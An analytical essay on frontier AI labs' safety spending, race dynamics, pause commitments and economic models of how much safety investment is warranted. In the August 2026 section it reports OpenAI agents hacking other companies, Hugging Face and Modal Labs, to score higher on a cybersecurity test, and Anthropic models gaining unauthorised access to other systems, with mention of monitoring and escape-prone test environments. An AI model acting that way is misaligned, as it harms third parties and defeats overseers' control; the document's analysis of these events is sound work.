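Four days after the *Financial Times* story, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards it requires for dangerous models. A new clause lets OpenAI lower those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm the rival's release, judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

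If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm but still annoy just as many honest customers. That is a reasonable argument for relaxing the safeguards, but doing so lets the least careful developer set the standard, and everyone else only has to do slightly better.

The test of whether a lab "meaningfully" adds to risk is also weak when several labs apply it separately. Suppose a careless rival raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 6%, and each of four other labs would add half a percentage point by relaxing its safeguards. Each could call its own contribution minor, but together the four would raise the chance from 6% to 8%, an increase of a third.

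The clause at least requires OpenAI to announce any use of it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, criticised a less visible change in the same revision, the removal of a general requirement to test fine-tuned versions of models. Those tests show what someone could make a model do with some extra training, and they take time and skill.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its firm promise to pause training with published goals and regular risk reports. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, had required it to pause training of more powerful models if it couldn't meet its own safety requirements for them. The revised policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still expects to delay development if it leads the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

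Anthropic gave its rivals' conduct as a main reason for its decision. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

The revision didn't directly cut any safety budget, but Anthropic gave up a promise that could later have become very expensive to keep. The remaining condition may not constrain the company often, because a lab can rarely be sure that it leads, and a leader whose rivals are a month behind can delay only about a month before losing its lead.

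### OpenAI slows down in August 2026

OpenAI made the clearest sacrifice of development time so far. On 21 July 2026, it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, in which its agents also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk, Constantin reported.

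After the breach, OpenAI stopped all frontier-model jobs in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked the other jobs one at a time. It also halted reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence about how the models behaved.

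If OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the research.

OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any part of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing once a model reached the critical level, so the written commitment seems to have influenced the decision. But OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

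The disruption went beyond the two weeks. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI gave no cost for the disruption or the shift in resources.

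If a hypothetical lab spends $1 billion a month on research chips and a pause leaves a fifth of them idle for two weeks, the lab wastes about $93 million. If engineers quickly find other work for those chips, it wastes much less, and the main effect of the pause is to delay the next model.

OpenAI seems to have kept its competitive position despite that delay. Mowshowitz partly blamed the strong new model, Astra, for Anthropic's slower third quarter, which ended only six weeks after OpenAI announced the pause.

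Anthropic didn't join in. Four days before the announcement, it said its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, after the company accidentally connected them to the internet.

OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival carried on, which a simple race model wouldn't predict. One explanation is that OpenAI had come to bear much of the risk itself. Its agents had attacked other companies, and it faced a voluntary government review of its models. It also risked losing staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause.

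Almost any company would have stopped some of the work, since even a lab with no interest in public safety would repair a test environment that its agents could escape from. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the hold on the largest run, because OpenAI was waiting for evidence about the models' behaviour as well as for better security. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that labs should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay for a fixed period. Freedman said the length of the effort would depend partly on market pressure.

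Anthropic had made a different kind of sacrifice in June, when it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A lab that restricts a model this way loses sales to customers who wanted the full model, but it can keep training at the same speed.

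### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons reached a crisis in February 2026, the same month the company dropped its pause promise. The Pentagon had insisted on using the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused and lost much more than the $200 million contract. Nolan reports that President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

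Anthropic sued, and in August a district court largely agreed with it, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might demand extra protections in their contracts.

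Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, and Altman said the agreement included similar limits on surveillance and weapons. So Anthropic refused even though it had good reason to expect that doing so would help a competitor.

This is good evidence that Anthropic will forgo revenue for a principle, but weaker evidence about its safety spending. The dispute was over how a customer could use finished models, and Anthropic's refusal did not fund any additional testing or research. The contract was also small, at about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Falling behind competitors would cost the company far more, which may be why it held firm on the contract but gave up its promise to pause.

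### The calls to slow down together

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In late July, 1,134 people who worked at companies building frontier models, including Amodei, signed an open letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI research in a way others could verify. According to Notebookcheck, the signatories didn't ask anyone to stop, and OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the letter as companies.

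Some staff wanted companies to do more than prepare. On 9 September, Nolan (2026) reported one public resignation in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Days later, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to improve its models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

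Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
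3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the same commitment, so Anthropic's example may have raised OpenAI's standards on this point. The second step faces a legal obstacle as well as a commercial one, because competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

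Other leaders disagreed about whether coordination was necessary:

| Leader | View of a coordinated slowdown | What he favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | In favour | Slower progress than would otherwise be possible, but no stop |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | In favour, with details to settle | A standards body, probably funded by the industry, to test models |
| Elon Musk, xAI | In favour | A week or two for competitors to examine each new model |
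| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomed "deliberate pacing" | Control by a much broader group than a few labs |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against | Each lab sets its own pace |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Against | Market forces, with no new laws |

Altman conceded that safety measures have significant costs but wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Zuckerberg argued that, despite competition, every lab has both the incentive and the ability to move at the pace that safe training requires, partly because it faces significant liability. Huang said companies should wait until they are confident of releasing something the market would appreciate. Zuckerberg's and Huang's arguments work best for failures that customers notice or courts can punish, and much less well for a rare disaster that mostly harms outsiders.

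Their positions on a slowdown partly match their commercial interests. A slowdown that applies to everyone tends to keep the leading labs ahead, which suits them better than Meta, whose models trail theirs. It might also reduce Nvidia's chip sales. Musk doesn't fit the pattern, since xAI also trails the leaders. Commercial interest doesn't make any of them wrong, but it is a reason to look at what they do as well as what they endorse.

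Critics doubted that words would change much. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, money that labs can recover only by staying competitive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said the top companies should simply not use their vast computing power to improve models. He said staff at these companies constantly ask themselves whether they should stop.

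### Why Anthropic says it can't slow down alone

Anthropic's prospectus kept the same distinction between acting alone and acting with other companies. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will bring in evaluators on its own but considers the rest of the plan useless unless the whole industry takes part. Anthropic also considers recursive self-improvement essential to keeping up with its rivals, though Amodei wanted to slow that process.

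Outside shareholders can't easily vote to make Anthropic keep racing its competitors. According to the prospectus, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects a majority of the board. Investors can still sell their shares, and employees who hold stock may dislike a falling price. But the decision to keep racing would belong mostly to the founders and the directors the trust elects.

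A lab that sincerely wants to slow down may still refuse to do it alone, as race models predict. A lab that would rather not slow down at all would say much the same thing. The following invented payoffs describe three labs, each facing one rival:

| Type of lab | Both slow down | Only this lab slows down | Only the rival slows down | Neither slows down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would keep an agreement | 10 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
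| Wants an agreement but would cheat | 10 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Would rather race | 5 | 0 | 10 | 7 |

Each of the three labs races if its rival does, because slowing down alone brings it nothing. The lab that would keep an agreement and the lab that would cheat both prefer a mutual slowdown to a mutual race, but an agreement with the lab that would cheat needs someone to enforce it. The third lab would rather race, and a mutual slowdown lowers its payoff from 7 to 5. It can still endorse a slowdown in public to help its reputation, as long as it expects the talks to fail.

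So a lab's call for an agreement is, by itself, weak evidence that it wants one. Suppose 90% of labs that want an agreement would call for one, and so would 60% of labs that would rather race. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a lab wanted an agreement should raise that estimate to only 60% after hearing its call.

Outsiders can learn more about a lab's sincerity from actions that would hurt an insincere lab. Evaluators inside a company make it harder to cheat, which is why Amodei calls them the key step for verification. In November Amodei also proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A lab that secretly wanted to race would take a risk by proposing such a law, though a leading lab might also hope that the law would protect its lead. Amodei presents coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which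 would appeal to a leading lab whether it wanted safety or wanted to protect its lead. Outsiders would learn more from an offer to slow down that gave a date, stated the amount, and named the rivals that would have to do the same first.

A lab that slows down alone may still reduce risk. In Gan's model it does, though by much less than a common rule would. That result depends on the model's assumptions. In practice, OpenAI slowed some work during its August pause and remained competitive, though it might not have after a longer slowdown.

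Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. He also says the company would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. Yet METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, based partly on data from the weeks after his first essay. Anthropic may still have moved more slowly than it could have.

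### Which decisions outsiders hear about

People with a stake in how these decisions look supplied most of the information about them:

| Decision | Main source | Part that rivals played |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter tests at OpenAI | Anonymous staff and testers | The cause, according to those sources |
| OpenAI's clause about rivals | OpenAI | A rival's conduct can trigger it |
| Anthropic's dropped pause promise | Anthropic | A main reason that it gave |
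| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI | OpenAI's announcement didn't mention them |
| Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms | Anthropic and the government | OpenAI quickly made its own agreement |

Staff usually leak decisions that anger them, and companies announce sacrifices they want credit for. A lab that quietly gave its testers two more weeks, or two fewer, would appear in neither group of cases, so counting the cases on each side is a poor way to estimate how often labs choose safety over speed. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI hardly appear in these cases, possibly because they disclose less rather than because they faced fewer conflicts.

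Even a well-documented decision doesn't show what a lab would have done without competitors. A monopolist might also shorten its tests, because tests cost money and it wants to earn a return on its chips. OpenAI's pause might have lasted longer if Anthropic had paused too, but it might have been shorter, or never happened, if OpenAI hadn't needed to compete for researchers who cared about safety.

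Labs could help researchers check whether tests get shorter in the weeks after a rival's release by publishing when testing of each model began and ended, and when they released it. Researchers would need dates for a few dozen models, and would have to allow for differences between them, since a small update needs less testing than a new flagship.

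## How much spending would be enough

Whether Anthropic's 6% of research compute is too little depends on how much safety spending would be best. Economists have tried to estimate that amount from the size of the risk and the value of the lives at stake. Others have proposed shares of research budgets or chips, mostly based on judgement. The answers range from nothing to more than a quarter of national income, because people disagree about how large the risk is and how much spending would reduce it.

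### A share of national income

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP, or yearly output) in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

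Jones then models a society that faces a single risk of extinction from AI at the end of a period of T years. Until then it spends a share s of its income on reducing the risk, which falls as spending rises:

δ(s) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αs)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove. The effectiveness of spending is α = −T ln(1 − ξ), where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate.

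| Input | Baseline | Range in Jones's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Fraction that money could remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Fraction of that removed by one year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones took the value of a life from government practice and assumed the other four inputs. Nobody has data on the two of these that describe how well spending works.

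Spending is socially optimal when

e^(αs) = αφδ₀V(1 − s)²

V is the value of the life a person would have left after the ten years, measured in years of consumption, and is about 122 in the baseline. The last term accounts for the fact that people miss a dollar more when they have less left to consume. With α at 6.93, the answer is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%.

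If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best amount to spend is 8.3% of GDP. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best amount is 5.9%. Valuing a future population as large as today's raises it to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the table. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

These percentages are probably too high, because the March 2025 version of the paper appears to mix two units of time. It measures spending against ten years of income but values a life in single years of consumption. In the baseline result, spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs a person about $88,000, using the paper's figure of $56,000 for annual consumption. That spending lowers the person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

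With both quantities in ten-year units, V falls from 122 to about 12. The same formula then gives 15.8% of GDP only if the extinction risk is 10%, and 8.3% if it is 5%. At the baseline risk of 1% it gives zero, and no spending is worthwhile until the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Counting future generations as Jones does also affects the result more than in the original version, since it would justify spending about 2.7% of GDP even at a 1% risk.

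The case for very large spending therefore depends on the risk being higher than Jones assumed. Some people think it is. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

The zero result is also no reason to cut what labs spend now. In Jones's formula, the first billion dollars is only slightly more useful than the hundredth, but in practice researchers would probably start with the cheapest and most promising work. If spending 0.1% of GDP a year for ten years removed 5% of the removable risk, the benefit would be about three times the cost at a 1% extinction risk.

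Jones's benchmark applies to a country, and no lab could meet it alone. One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about 16 times Anthropic's annual spending on compute at its early 2026 rate. Jones also defines mitigation broadly. Most of the "spending" on Covid-19 was lost economic activity, so developing AI more slowly could count too.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) estimate how much people would pay to eliminate existential risk from AI. Even if the risk were around 1%, near the low end of AI experts' estimates, their ideal planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal".

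To set a budget, one has to know what the money would buy as well as how much people would be willing to pay for the result. A patient might pay $50,000 for a cure, but this doesn't mean that hospitals should spend $50,000 per patient on a treatment that may not work.

### Dividing one lab's chips

Gan considers a single lab whose compute a regulator can move between uses. As in Gan's race model, half of the compute starts in capability research and 5% in safety research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. The other 45% serves customers, and the lab's total compute doubles every six months.

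The regulator in the model can reduce what customers receive over that period by 11.5%, equal to about two months of average service. If it uses that reduction to fund a constant safety share, the share rises to 14.8% and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Spending the same budget early works better. The best rule Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research, returns to 5% once AI has made half of the period's capability gains, and lowers the probability to 51%.

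Early safety work has two advantages in the model. What researchers learn in the first months protects against every later danger, and customers lose less from the work while models are still weak and there are few chips.

The fall from 25% to 14% comes from the same calculation with a lower starting risk. In both cases, the rule cuts the danger that accumulates over the takeoff period by nearly half. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 5%, the rule lowers it to 2.6%.

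Larger sacrifices by customers reduce the risk further, but by less and less:

| Service that customers give up | Only customers pay | Capability research can pay too, and customers can use the chips it frees at the end | Capability research can pay too, but customers can't use those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 15% |

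Doubling the safety budget from 34.5% of compute to 69.1%, the largest customer-funded budget, lowers the risk by only 6 percentage points if capability research keeps its full share. If capability research can shrink too, the risk falls by 13 or 14 points. By that stage there is little compute left to take from customers, and slowing research also leaves more time to learn before dangerous capabilities arrive.

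Most of the inputs are assumptions. The 75% risk and the length of the takeoff come from the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. That is the same group's figure for a strict safety regime. The model also assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and that the rest grows with the square root of the safety share. Under these assumptions, raising the share from 5% to 20% speeds up learning by half, and doubling the speed would require a 45% share.

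Another assumption is that the danger ends when the takeoff does. When Gan dropped this assumption for a lab with a fixed safety share, the probability of catastrophe was 99%, even with the extra safety compute. The 51% and 14% therefore indicate how a lab might use a given amount of compute well, but they can't establish how much would be enough.

The model may be more useful for deciding where extra safety compute should come from. In Gan's baseline, it should come from capability research when that research takes more than about 64% of the total, because a large programme loses little time when it gives up a few chips. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. This suggests capability research is the better source, though the 73% also includes free users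 and the company's internal use.

### A third, a quarter, and the nuclear comparison

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made the best-known proposal in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023). They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, a share they described as comparable to funding for capabilities. They based the proposal on the stakes and the many unsolved problems, not on a calculation of how much risk a third would remove. They also acknowledged that technical work might not solve these problems in time.

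If two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending went to research, a third of that research compute would have cost about $2 billion in the first half of 2026, while 6% would have cost $358 million. The true gap is probably smaller, because Bengio, Hinton and colleagues include in their third ethical use and some defences against misuse that Anthropic may have left out of its 6%.

Lifland and colleagues suggest minimum shares of all compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety work that the lab publishes, which would leave 5% for everything else. They describe their ideas as the product of "the better part of a week", and they want the government to adjust the minimums after measuring how fast capabilities are growing.

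The example in Dean and Larsen's proposal is less drastic. Capability research falls from 64% of all compute to 19%, and most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. Safeguard classifiers and research without capability benefits each rise from 4% to 11%. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement by AI, by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking control.

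How similar these proposals look depends on the total used to calculate each share. In Dean and Larsen's example, safety research rises from 6% to 37% of research compute, slightly more than the third that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want. Under Lifland and colleagues' minimums, safety research would get at least 83% of the compute that doesn't serve customers.

| Proposal | Amount for safety | Share of what | Basis |
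|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues | At least a third | Research and development budget | The stakes, and parity with capabilities |
| Lifland and colleagues | 25%, as an example | All compute | Judgement, with later adjustment |
| Dean and Larsen | 11% for research and 11% for classifiers, as an example | All compute | A plan to slow capability research |

A fourth figure, 25% of compute, is based on safety spending in the nuclear industry. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites sources that put safety at 20% to 30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs, and takes the midpoint. The commitment would begin when models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks.

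The post derives the score of 205 by comparing Chernobyl with the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and from the hack at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169. If danger doubles with every 5 points, as ptd assumes, a model that scores 205 would be about 150 times as dangerous, enough for damage on the scale of Chernobyl. The author calls this assumption "heavily simplified and inaccurate" and says 25% would obviously not be enough.

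More basically, the nuclear share is a poor guide to AI because reactor engineers know what a containment building is for and roughly what it costs, while much of a frontier lab's safety budget pays for finding out what would work at all. Safety's share of construction costs also depends on the price of everything else, so cheaper turbines would raise it without making the plant safer. And the nuclear industry reached its level of spending under strict regulation, which Hausman considered essential to reactor safety. But the comparison makes a 25% share seem less outlandish, since the nuclear industry has spent that much and still sold electricity.

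Lifland and colleagues also propose limiting the risk itself, which avoids having to guess the right share. For example, companies might have to keep existential risk below 1% a month. A lab could meet the limit by spending more on safety, choosing safer but less efficient methods, or slowing down. But 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year, which most people would consider very high. Independent assessors would also have to agree on a number that nobody can measure directly.

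### What AI researchers want

Surveys are the main evidence on what people in the field think, and they mostly find support for more safety work. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with the present. Of the 1,329 who answered this question, 70% wanted it prioritised more.

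That majority has been fairly stable. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety to have higher priority, up from 47% in a 2016 survey. The definitions changed between the surveys, which may explain some of the rise. The 2021 paper described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Almost any developer would want more of that, and much of it is mixed-purpose work.

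None of these answers includes an amount. Someone who wants safety's share to rise from 6% to 7% counts as much towards the 70% as someone who wants it to rise to 50%. The question was also about society as a whole, so a respondent might have wanted more public funding for universities and no change in the labs' own spending.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a newer survey, seems to point the other way. It analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024 and found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Asked for their biggest worry, only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation.

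The two results are compatible. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction could still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Labs' safety teams work on malicious use as well as loss of control, so a researcher who never thinks about extinction may still want them to have more staff. The newer survey mostly weakens the idea that researchers support safety work because they fear extinction.

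O'Donovan and colleagues criticise Grace's survey for asking researchers to forecast events as if they had privileged knowledge of them. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. The criticism matters more for the 5% and 10% risk estimates than for the question about priorities, which asks only for an opinion. Low response rates are also a problem for this kind of research. Only about 5% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed their survey, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so.

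Researchers may have become more worried since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That is a stronger demand than more safety spending, and it could come from people who doubt that spending would help.

### Money from outside the companies

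Governments and foundations also fund safety work. If they paid for most of the necessary work, a low share of lab budgets going to safety would matter less.

The public commitments are small by the industry's standards. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute in 2023. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the equivalent American institute in 2024. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, then the largest foundation in the field and now called Coefficient Giving, invited applications for about $40 million in technical safety grants. Together these come to roughly $175 million, which is only half of what six months of safety compute probably cost Anthropic in 2026, though the list is incomplete and the commitments date from different years.

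When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation received a stake in the company worth about $130 billion and made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience". The announcement didn't say how the money would be divided or when it would be spent. If a tenth of the $25 billion went to safety over ten years, it would provide $250 million a year, more than all three of the older commitments combined.

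But the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's commercial success. If a safety measure lowered the company's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.3 billion. It might still pay for research that criticises OpenAI, but a grant recipient could reasonably worry about this conflict of interest.

Outside money adds less to total safety spending if labs cut their own in response. Suppose a foundation gives a university group $10 million to develop a method of detecting deceptive models. If no lab would have paid for this work, total spending rises by the full $10 million. If a lab would have spent $6 million on the same problem but now waits for the university's results, total spending rises by only $4 million. The theory of public goods predicts some of this waiting, but no study appears to have measured how much occurs.

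Outside funding is less likely to replace a lab's own spending when it pays for work the lab can't do credibly itself, such as checking its own claims. A government institute that tests a model before release provides an independent opinion, which the lab couldn't produce however much it spent. Such funding may even lead the lab to spend more, because its staff have to prepare the model, answer questions and fix what the testers find.

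Companies also contribute to outside safety funds. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025, with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among its backers. Adding the fund to the companies' safety budgets would count some of the same money twice.

Outside researchers also face limits that money doesn't remove. They usually can't study a model before its release or see how a lab trained it, and few have the chips to repeat a large experiment. A dollar spent inside a lab may therefore achieve more on some problems than a dollar spent outside, so outside funding doesn't fully replace a lab's own safety spending even when the totals match.

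### Would more money achieve anything?

Even if reducing the risk would bring a large benefit, more spending is justified only if it reduces the risk. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research into AI reliability and security, describes two obstacles: too few researchers have the necessary skills, and nobody knows which areas would reduce risk the most for the effort.

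If the number of qualified people is fixed, a larger budget mostly raises their pay. Dividing 1% of US GDP among the estimated 604 full-time technical safety researchers in 2025 would give each about $480 million a year. Part of even a much smaller budget would have to go to training new people, who need a year or more before they contribute much.

Labs can work around the shortage of safety researchers in ways that universities can't. They employ thousands of engineers who could move to safety work, as some of Anthropic's did before it released Fable 5. AI agents also now do a good deal of research, and a lab with enough chips can run more of them within days. The shortage is therefore a weaker excuse for giving safety a small share of compute than it was in 2023, as long as someone can check the agents' work.

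OpenAI's Superalignment team kept asking for more chips, which suggests that at least some safety researchers could have used more compute. More compute would probably help a lab where safety researchers wait in a queue for chips, but it would probably do little where they leave their chips idle. Labs could publish the length of that queue without revealing any research.

Additional safety work can also make AI more dangerous if it speeds up capability research. For example, a method that makes a model follow complicated instructions more reliably may make it a better AI researcher. Gan tested how much this would matter to a regulator that had to fix a lab's compute shares in advance, without knowing how safety research would turn out. The fixed rule was never more than 0.28 percentage points worse than the best choice with full knowledge when safety work had no effect on capabilities, but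 it could be 5.9 points worse at the 11.5% budget when safety work sped them up.

In the worst combination Gan considered, safety research was unproductive, its lessons didn't carry over well to stronger models, and it advanced capabilities. The probability of catastrophe was then 98%, higher than the 75% in the scenario with no extra safety compute. The 98% scenario also had less favorable assumptions, so the extra compute didn't necessarily cause the whole increase. Still, the result means that a fixed share of compute for safety offers little protection if the research it supports fails.

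Publishing safety findings benefits every lab, but it has a similar drawback, because rivals also receive whatever helps capabilities. The publication rule that Lifland and colleagues want might therefore discourage some valuable safety research that has commercial uses, as well as capability research mislabelled as safety.

### If the risk is small

People who think a catastrophe is very unlikely can accept the economic argument and still conclude that labs spend enough. Jones's original formula gives an optimal spending level of zero when the extinction risk is 0.1%, and also when the risk is 1% but spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline. After the correction for units, the formula gives zero in many more cases.

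This position is reasonable for large national programmes but less persuasive as a defence of every lab's current budget, because much safety work addresses smaller, more likely harms. A classifier that costs $27 million a year and prevents $100 million of expected damage is worthwhile even if AI could never threaten humanity.

If AI would cure diseases, safety measures that delay it would also delay those cures, and more people would die. Jones notes that one of his earlier papers found relatively large risks worth taking if AI reduces mortality. This concern about delay applies most to pauses and long testing periods. It hardly applies to monitoring that runs alongside normal work, or to safety research that a lab funds by giving fewer free users access to its best model.

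Another sceptical argument is that the money should go elsewhere. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the argument that AI could threaten humanity's existence only through human failings, so reducing those failings would reduce the threat. Since society already has other reasons to work on them, the argument goes, it has little need to devote significant resources to scenarios such as an AI takeover.

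The last step of the argument, which the paper identifies as open to debate, is the weakest. Better-run companies and more careful users would lower the risk, but the argument holds only if they lower it so far that nothing else is worth paying for. If carelessness leads a lab to release a model with harmful aims, for example, a more careful lab would still need a way to find out what the model's aims are. Researchers don't yet have a reliable way to do this, and a large part of a safety budget goes to developing one.
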